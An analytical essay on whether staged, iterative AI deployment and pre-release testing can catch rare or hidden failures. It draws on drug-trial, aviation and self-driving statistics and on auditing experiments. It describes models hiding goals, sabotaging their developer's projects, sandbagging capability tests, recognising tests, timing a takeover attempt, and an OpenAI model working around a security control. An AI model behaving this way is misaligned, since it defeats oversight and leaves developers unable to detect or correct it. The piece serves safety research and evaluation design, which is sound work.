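Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks developers can do most of their learning from failure safely. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he objects to the book's sharp line between Before, when AI is too weak to take over, and After, when it could. He argues that developers give models tasks that take minutes, then hours, then days, and that each stage extends what they know only a little further. In his version of the story of Bob, who stands for the AI, there are many generations of Bob, and one serves as mayor of a real town before a later one governs a province. For the plan to fail without warning, he argues, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

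Barak expects misaligned models to cause increasingly large failures long before one could cause a catastrophe. Many copies of models from several companies will be running, and some would reveal their misalignment. Defenders will also have better AI. He doesn't assume that this will end well, since people may explain the failures away, but he says they would then have missed many chances.

Few of Barak's critics deny that gradually rising stakes are safer than one large step, but they question whether a gradual path exists. Some abilities grow smoothly, as when a network memorises more multiplication facts, while others may appear suddenly, as when it works out the general method and can multiply numbers it has never seen. However small the steps are, one of them will be the first at which a model could succeed in taking control. One commenter replied to Barak that even if progress is continuous,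 the lessons from failures people survive must still apply to one they wouldn't survive.

Another commenter in the same discussion imagined a model with the goal of taking control. Its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when it estimates that chance at 23 per cent. For 22 days it looks harmless. But if testers can make it overestimate its chances by five points, it makes its attempt on day 18, when its true chance is 18 per cent. If it waits until it is 99 per cent sure, the same trick exposes it only when its true chance is 94 per cent. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a model would reason this way, but the example shows how capability can rise gradually without the gradual rise in visible failures that Barak's argument relies on.

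Barak thinks it very unlikely that a model would care only about taking over, identify with its successors, and wait for one of them to act. He agrees that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, is among the hardest things to study.

So far, events fit his expectation better than Yudkowsky's. The long-running OpenAI model that staff lost access to in 2026 misbehaved under limited, monitored use, and the company responded before anything catastrophic happened. But according to OpenAI, the model in one case openly told its user that it was working around a security control, so the episode is poor evidence about whether the company would catch a model that hid its misbehavior.

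Repairing faults after they appear is also a different skill from anticipating them. A company that has fixed three unexpected problems in a row has shown that it is good at repairs, but it predicted none of them. If it had predicted all three, there would be better reason to trust it with a fault that must be found before it causes harm. Repairs can also hide faults. *AGI Ruin* warns that training a model against a detector of bad intentions partly improves the model's intentions and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Will there be warning shots?* that people would struggle to learn from a near miss, because nobody can yet analyse in detail what went wrong inside an AI.

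### Conditions for safe trial and error

These arguments are easier to compare if we treat trial and error as a loop. A model fails, someone notices, the developer corrects the fault, and the lesson makes the next model safer. For the loop to work, the failure must be visible. The harm must also be limited, and it roughly equals the daily harm multiplied by the days it takes to notice and correct the fault. Someone must be able to reverse the harm, or at least stop it and recover. The lesson must apply to the next model. Finally, correction must be faster than growth in capability. If a company needs six months to understand a fault and releases a new model every two months, it will apply each lesson to a model three generations after the one that failed.

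The three faults in the table meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | A chatbot's tone | Help with cyberattacks | A model that hides its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Mostly, though some users enjoy flattery | Partly, since attackers hide and victims may notice late | No, for as long as the hiding works |
| Harm is limited | Usually | Depends on the target | Only while the model's access is limited |
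| Harm is reversible | Usually | Often not, since nobody can recall stolen data | Perhaps not |
| Lessons transfer | Mostly | Partly, since attackers change their methods | Doubtful, since a more capable model may hide better |
| Correction is faster than growth | Usually | Doubtful, since many organisations must repair their own software | Unknown |

Trial and error works well for adjusting a chatbot's tone. If a new version is curt or preachy, millions of users notice, and the company can restore the old one the same day. But a flattering model may encourage someone in a mental health crisis to do something harmful, which a later version can't undo.

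A company that hosts its model can cut off a cyberattacker quickly, but it can't repair hospital systems the attacker has already damaged. The owners of vulnerable software also have to find and install fixes, so much of the correction has to happen outside the company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders before powerful means of attack become widespread. This is a good reason to give defenders a model first, but a poor reason to wait for real attacks to learn from, because testers can run attacks against copies of the same systems and restore the copies afterwards.

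A model that hides its aims fails the first condition, which undermines the others. Adding users would help very little, since each of them would see a helpful model. The developer would need to find the problem without relying on the model to misbehave where people can see it.

OpenAI has moved towards accepting the last condition, that correction must keep up. In 2025 it presented steady growth as a fact that made learning possible, but by August 2026 it was treating the pace as something it had to control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, in addition to the hold on its largest planned run. The monitoring OpenAI added uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A month later, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global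 affairs officer, wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" and said that Astra had to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but the process it now describes is much closer to staged release with gates.

### Whether small advances need stages

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, has argued that there is little need to release hosted models in stages. Few releases advance the frontier much, he wrote, and small advances hardly need to be phased in. In his view, staged release adds almost nothing if a company tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, makes its model hard to misuse and monitors how customers use it.

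He didn't think any company did all of this well. He thought staged release matters more where the other checks are weak, and he tentatively suggested that companies first release a frontier model without customer fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, both of which can make it more dangerous. Scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Alternatively, a company could give fine-tuning and scaffolding to trusted users first. Restricting scaffolding is difficult because customers normally build their own, so a company would have to use limits on use, monitoring and terms of service.

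His argument has two further limits. A model that is hardly more capable than its predecessor may still have an unpatched fault, such as a new way around its safeguards, that somewhat broader testing would find. And if the developer plans to publish the weights, it should first offer even a slightly improved model through hosted access, because it can't correct the copies afterwards.

Another reason for Stein-Perlman's doubts was that models had not yet reached the warning signs for dangerous capabilities. He expected staged release to matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Cybersecurity may well have reached that point by August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was at OpenAI's Critical level in that field.

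Judging each release by the size of its step can also miss gradual improvement. Ten successive improvements of 5 per cent compound to 63 per cent, so a company that compares each model only with the one before may never find a step large enough to require staged deployment. It would do better to compare each new model with the last one that went through the full process.

### What a stage needs

People often compare staged release with drug trials, which show how a real stage differs from a slow launch. In phase 1, doctors give a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of patients. The sponsor has to answer each phase's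 question well enough before moving on. In large trials, researchers also write stopping rules in advance, and an independent committee watches the results and can recommend ending the trial early.

A small group doesn't make a stage safe if the stage moves too fast for anyone to learn from it. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. Within hours all six were seriously ill and their organs began to fail, though they survived. The animal tests hadn't predicted this reaction. The doctors had also started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last volunteers had received the drug before anyone knew what it was doing to the first. An official inquiry recommended leaving time between doses for the first people to receive such a drug.

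A stage for an AI model could follow the same pattern. Suppose a company gives 40 vetted firms a model that is good at finding security flaws, to learn whether it stays within the systems its users have permission to test. The exit criterion could be 10,000 monitored tasks with no serious breach and an explanation for every minor one, although it would take some statistics to work out how strong that evidence would be. A stopping rule could suspend everyone's access after one confirmed intrusion into an outsider's network. The company would publish all this before the stage began, and someone who doesn't answer to the product team would judge the results.

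Current practice falls short of this. Anthropic's condition for opening up its Mythos-class models was sufficient safeguards, but it didn't specify what would count as sufficient. OpenAI says it wants more evidence of alignment before its largest training run, but doesn't say how much would be enough. It does have a stopping rule for some of its internal work. If monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

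The comparison with drug trials is imperfect in several ways. A drug is the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, but an AI company usually changes the model or its safeguards after each stage, which is part of the purpose of staging. The company then has to decide which earlier results still apply, since they came from a slightly different system. Unlike a drug, a model can also sometimes recognise that it is in a trial.

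Some users of a model will deliberately look for the worst thing it can do, unlike patients taking a drug. A trial with cooperative firms therefore provides little evidence of how the model holds up against criminals. The results are also less independent of one another than in a drug trial. Patients' bodies differ, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so once somebody finds a trick that works on one copy, others can use it on all of them the same day.

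People in a drug trial have agreed to take the risk, and they bear most of the harm. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during a trial, it can harm patients who never agreed to the risk. This is a reason to keep early testing inside closed copies of real systems for longer than the comparison with drug trials would suggest.

Finally, drug makers can spend years on trials partly because patents keep competitors from selling the same drug. An AI company that spent three years testing a model would end up with one that nobody wanted, and its staff might well have been using a more powerful successor during the tests. Its stages have to last weeks or months, so they can only find faults that show up in that time.

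## How much a finite number of tests can show

A test run of a million conversations, or a release stage that lasts two weeks, can reveal only the faults that occur during it. This limits how rare a fault testing before release and staged release can be expected to reveal, and the limit can be calculated.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers draw n conversations at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, they can still put an upper bound on p. By convention, they choose the value of p at which seeing no failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), so np is about −ln(0.05), or 2.996. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

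Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming no complications from endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3 per cent, though the true rate may be far lower.

A company that has run a million test conversations without a failure can put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. If its service handles a billion conversations a week, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a week.

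*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million tests would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. Ten million tests would raise the chance to 63 per cent, and about 30 million would raise it to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in five, they need about 150 million tests for the same 95 per cent chance.

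### A staged release in numbers

The same failure can illustrate what a staged release adds. Suppose again that it happens once in 10 million conversations, and that the service handles a billion conversations a week when everyone has access. Monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting each failure, and the company takes three days to withdraw the model after the first detection. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

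Monitoring has a one-in-five chance of detecting each failure, so the first detection comes, on average, at the fifth failure. Failures happen more slowly in a smaller stage, but this average stays the same.

At full traffic, the model fails 100 times a week and monitoring detects 20 of those failures, so the first detection takes about eight hours on average. Another 43 failures happen during the three days before the model is withdrawn. At 1 per cent of traffic, the model fails once a week, so the first detection takes about five weeks on average, but only 0.4 more failures happen during the three days before withdrawal.

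| Share of traffic | Average time to first detection | Average failures up to first detection | Average failures during the delay | Chance of detection within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 weeks | 5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10% | 3.5 days | 5 | 4.3 | 98% |
| 100% | 8 hours | 5 | 43 | Almost 100% |

Staging therefore limits the harm done while the company responds, but it slows discovery. A company that spends two weeks at 1 per cent will find this fault only a third of the time. Otherwise it will release the model to everyone with the fault still in place.

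Going straight from two weeks at 1 per cent to full access lowers the average total from 48 failures to about 34. Adding a middle stage of two weeks at 10 per cent lowers it to between 8 and 9. The small stage protects against common faults, which would do a lot of damage in the first hours of a full release, and the middle stage has enough traffic to reveal rarer ones.

The company can also respond faster. Cutting the delay from three days to three hours would reduce the 43 later failures at full traffic to about two, without any staging. Better monitoring helps at every stage size. If the company detected 80 per cent of failures instead of 20, the first detection would come after 1.25 failures on average, and the company would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault during the two-week stage at 1 per cent of traffic.

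A deployment stage with no detected failures is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If releasing a model to 1 per cent of users for two weeks covers 20 million conversations, but monitoring detects only a fifth of failures, the stage provides as much evidence as 4 million fully monitored conversations. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.75 in a million, or 750 failures a week once everyone has access.

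Staged deployment doesn't solve the problem when even one failure would be unacceptable. Five failures before the first detection may be tolerable if the model reveals a private address, but not if it helps someone release a dangerous virus. Even perfect after-the-fact monitoring would detect the first failure only once it had happened. For harms this severe, the company needs evidence that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards will block the attempt.

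Engineers have studied the same trade-off in self-driving cars. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that releasing a car whose safety is still uncertain may be tolerable if its makers can rely on feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty aggressively. The two-week stage at 1 per cent in the example above would not meet that condition, because the feedback takes five weeks to arrive.

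*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal method that Bishop and colleagues developed from this idea. Assessors calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that the cars will run without failure over a limited future period. Exposure is small at first, and the bound rises as the cars continue to operate safely. An AI company could use such a bound to decide when a deployment stage can end, although the company would need to defend the assumptions behind the bound.

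### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Regulators wanted critical systems in passenger aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software was extremely reliable. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t0 without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of a billion hours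 without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one, which is more than 100,000 years.

If we count conversations instead of hours, a million conversations without a failure give about a one in a thousand chance that the next billion will also have none. This figure is pessimistic because developers usually know something about a model before they test it. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence has to come from that prior knowledge. If engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe the system meets that target before they start testing.

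A good track record can support such belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last ten models were all safe could claim an 11/12 chance that the next one will be safe, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

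They also examined stepwise improvement, in which engineers make one small change at a time and leave each version in use long enough to build up a convincing record. This is close to the reasoning behind iterative deployment. They accept that the method can justify trust in a product, as long as its parts interact in simple and well-understood ways. In some large programs, however, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Neural networks fit the condition about simple interactions poorly, because further training has side effects.

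Removing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, so those that remain are rare and hard to find. A fall in user complaints is therefore evidence that common faults are being removed, but only weak evidence about rare ones.

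In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running one copy day and night would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

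Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then checked whether engineers could save time by fixing faults along the way and extrapolating the improvement. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the improvement continued at the same rate, engineers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last fault they had to remove.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would shrink to about 16 months. Language models partly fit this exception, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and a short conversation takes only seconds. A large developer could run thirty million test conversations. But a person or a program has to judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli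 note that this often takes much longer than producing it. Repeating an agent's two-day task millions of times would also be much more expensive than repeating a short conversation.

Both papers argue that engineers could build a sufficiently reliable system and still not know that they had succeeded. One response is to demand less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must have separate safety mechanisms. An AI company can similarly limit which systems a model can reach, rather than trying to prove that the model will never misuse them.

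Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

That is the best case, because real cars will sometimes kill people. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, and more if the difference were smaller.

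Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. The fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months, to show that it injured people no more often than human drivers did. Similarly, AI companies can soon learn how often a model invents a fact, but they can't infer from that how often it will do something catastrophic unless they have reason to think the two rates are correlated.

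Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of tests, pilot studies before widespread use, and regulation that can change as evidence comes in, rather than keeping self-driving cars off the roads until they had driven billions of miles. If the cars are safer than human drivers, more people would die during the wait. This is a serious argument for releasing AI models under uncertainty too, but it depends on a comparison with existing harm. Researchers can count the deaths human drivers cause, but nobody has a comparable baseline for many of the dangers that worry AI developers.

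### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ordinary tests record only whether each answer was bad, so they can miss cases where a model refused a dangerous request but was very close to answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what they call each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad answer. Testers can estimate this by sending the same request many times or, for one particular answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text in that answer.

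Most of the danger usually comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a dangerous answer, and a larger pool will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the pool grows. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the tenth worst produces a dangerous answer once in 10^8 attempts, and the worst once in 10^4. Going from the top tenth of requests to the top hundredth has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 1,000 requests will produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 10,000 once in ten. A tester who tried each of the original 100 requests once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

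The researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

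They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent did. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

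These results are impressive for so few requests, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Most of the misuse forecasts also covered only the probability of one exact sentence, though many other sentences would have revealed the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers looked for any answer containing a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether some request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

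The method assumes that test requests come from the same pool as later ones, and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any they checked. They expect the line to hold, but it is fitted to ten points, and an error in its slope would make predictions worse the further it is extended.

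Estimating how often a model gives a rare bad answer by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sampled harmful answers from it much more often, and then corrected for the difference in how likely each version was to give them. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it once in 100,000, each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from repeatedly sampling the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

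Their results also show that a single attempt reveals little. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. The researchers tested small models on single questions. Their method needs access to a model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it on a closed model.

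*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produced the most extreme behaviour and searches for similar prompts that go further. If one in ten prompts passes the first of five increasingly strict thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all five is one in 100,000. The researchers used this method to measure excessively long answers in 12 models, including two leading commercial ones, and repetitive answers in ten of them. Developers can use the resulting probabilities to compare models. But the prompts come from an artificial pool, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour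 occurs in real use.

### When the calculations fail

The rule of three depends on test conversations being independent random draws from the same pool as future use. Attackers instead try one wording after another until something works. A failure that occurs once in 10 million ordinary conversations may occur in half of the conversations with someone who knows the right wording. Angell and colleagues found that even paraphrases not designed as attacks could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One model's probability of helping to spread xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent when they reworded the request.

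The pool also changes as people find new uses for a model. Suppose a failure can happen only when the model manages someone's bank account, and one test conversation in 10,000 involves this. A million tests without a failure then include only 100 relevant ones, so the failure rate in bank-account conversations could be as high as 3 per cent. If the company launches a banking service and these conversations rise to one in 100, the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 300 in a million, although the model hasn't changed.

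Evidence from an earlier stage has the same weakness. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new setting. The assessors start out 80 per cent confident that the car is safe enough and 90 per cent confident that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. With 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises their confidence only from 84 to 90 per cent, where it levels off. An AI company that moves from vetted partners to the public faces the same kind of limit, with less reason to believe that the new users are no more dangerous than the old ones.

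A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100 and always behaves well in those, only 10,000 of a million clean tests provide evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, even a billion tests provide no such evidence. Developers then gain more from making tests harder to distinguish from real use, as OpenAI tries to do with deployment simulation, than from running more tests.

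## Experiments on whether red-teaming and capability tests find what is there

Running many test conversations is of little use if the testers don't recognise failures. To measure how often they do, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it.

Software engineers have long used the same idea, called error seeding. Suppose they add 50 bugs to a program, and testers find 40 of them along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. The testers have caught 80 per cent of the planted bugs. If they are equally good at catching unplanted bugs, the program had about 25 of those, and about five remain.

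A good experiment includes sound models as well as flawed ones, because testers who call every model dangerous will never miss a flawed one. It measures both the share of flawed models that testers catch, called sensitivity, and the share of sound models that they wrongly call dangerous.

### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. To do this, they trained it on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general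 aim. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since that team may have been unlucky. People who join an auditing game also expect to find something, unlike company staff doing routine checks.

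Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic therefore gave the model to automated investigators, which can start fresh any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single investigator found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time and often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and looking inside the network were key to finding the aim, which supports the idea that the fourth human team failed because it lacked access. However, the researchers had developed the investigator on the same game, so it may do worse on other models.

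Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once. These produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

A larger set of flawed models gives a better idea of how much these results depend on the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stricter than the other.

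The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. One correct guess was enough to succeed. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

The method the researchers used to plant a flaw affected detection at least as much as the auditor's choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the auditor caught 51 per cent of the flaws in models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. It caught 22 per cent in models that were trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confessing. In this second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

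Some tools made the auditor worse. One meant to make the models more honest cut the auditor's success rate to 22 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a tool will improve an audit, even if the tool works well in tests on its own.

These success rates determine how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw before the audit, and that the auditor never accuses a sound model. On the easiest group of models, the best tool caught 87 per cent of flaws, so a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.5 per cent. If the tool caught only 22 per cent, the chance would fall only to 8 per cent. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know which catch rate is closer to its own. Assuming that the auditor never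 accuses a sound model is also generous, and AuditBench couldn't test this because all its models had planted flaws.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) is an automated auditor that tests AI agents for sabotage. In simulations of 17 scenarios designed to tempt them, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, and many of these cases involved overeagerness. Without knowing what share of sabotage the auditor detects, nobody can tell how much it missed.

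### An audit of known saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal systems. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own projects, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

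He sorted all five correctly, and was more than 97 per cent confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so this is good evidence that the audit can work, but not a precise measure of how often it does.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, it nearly always identified the sabotage by the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A company that drops human review to save time could miss evidence it has already collected.

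The researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide, and the hidden goal appeared in some models' written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and they have not seen their automated auditors investigate such cases effectively.

### Models that hide what they can do

Models can also sandbag capability tests, meaning they perform below their real ability, so a developer may choose safeguards that are too weak.

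*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret password. The researchers used the password to prove that these models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

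The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, but wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers. They judged the other sandbagger, Cedar, to be the only model fit for release. Its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. One of the sound models really was weak, but the makers had padded it with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly.

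The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They raised their estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent, and correctly cleared one model that was not sandbagging. But they now doubted that the model they had caught earlier was sandbagging, so their score rose only to two out of five. They had run out of time to train that model on the hacking test where it was holding back, and later analysis indicated that doing so would probably have exposed it.

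Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training them on other tasks or training them not to refuse requests did not. But training on a correct answer sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A developer deciding on safeguards may not need that proof. It can train the model on a few correct answers and act on the higher score, whatever caused the rise. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging. However, correct answers will be difficult to supply if the test is meant to find out whether a model can do something no expert has done. The researchers also caution that a model locked by a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags because of its own goals.

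Looking inside the model has not yet solved the detection problem. In the contest, probes gave some correct warnings that the testers didn't trust enough to use, but the double negatives also triggered the probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probe results varied from model to model and did not carry over well from one type of deception to another.

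Nobody has shown that frontier models sandbag in real tests of their own accord. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some could sandbag when told to, but it found no case of a model doing so spontaneously. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 during internal use had found no spontaneous cases either. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the contest suggests that testers could miss a model that sandbags skillfully.

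### The elicitation gap

A model can also score below its real ability because testers didn't give it the right help. Elicitation is the effort to bring out its full ability, for example with better instructions, tools, extra training or more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference between an ordinary test score and what the model can do with the best available help.

The UK AI Security Institute measured part of this gap on its cybersecurity tasks. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a leading model, including its instructions and tools, without changing the model itself. The share of tasks it completed rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to reach a 25 per cent success rate. A hacker with a fixed budget could therefore make nearly eight times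 as many attempts.

A ten-point difference can change the decision for a company with a release threshold. Suppose its rules require stronger safeguards for any model that completes 40 per cent of these tasks, and a new model completes 33 per cent with basic scaffolding. Two more weeks of work could take it over the threshold. The company can do that work before it decides, or apply the safeguards at a lower score to leave a margin.

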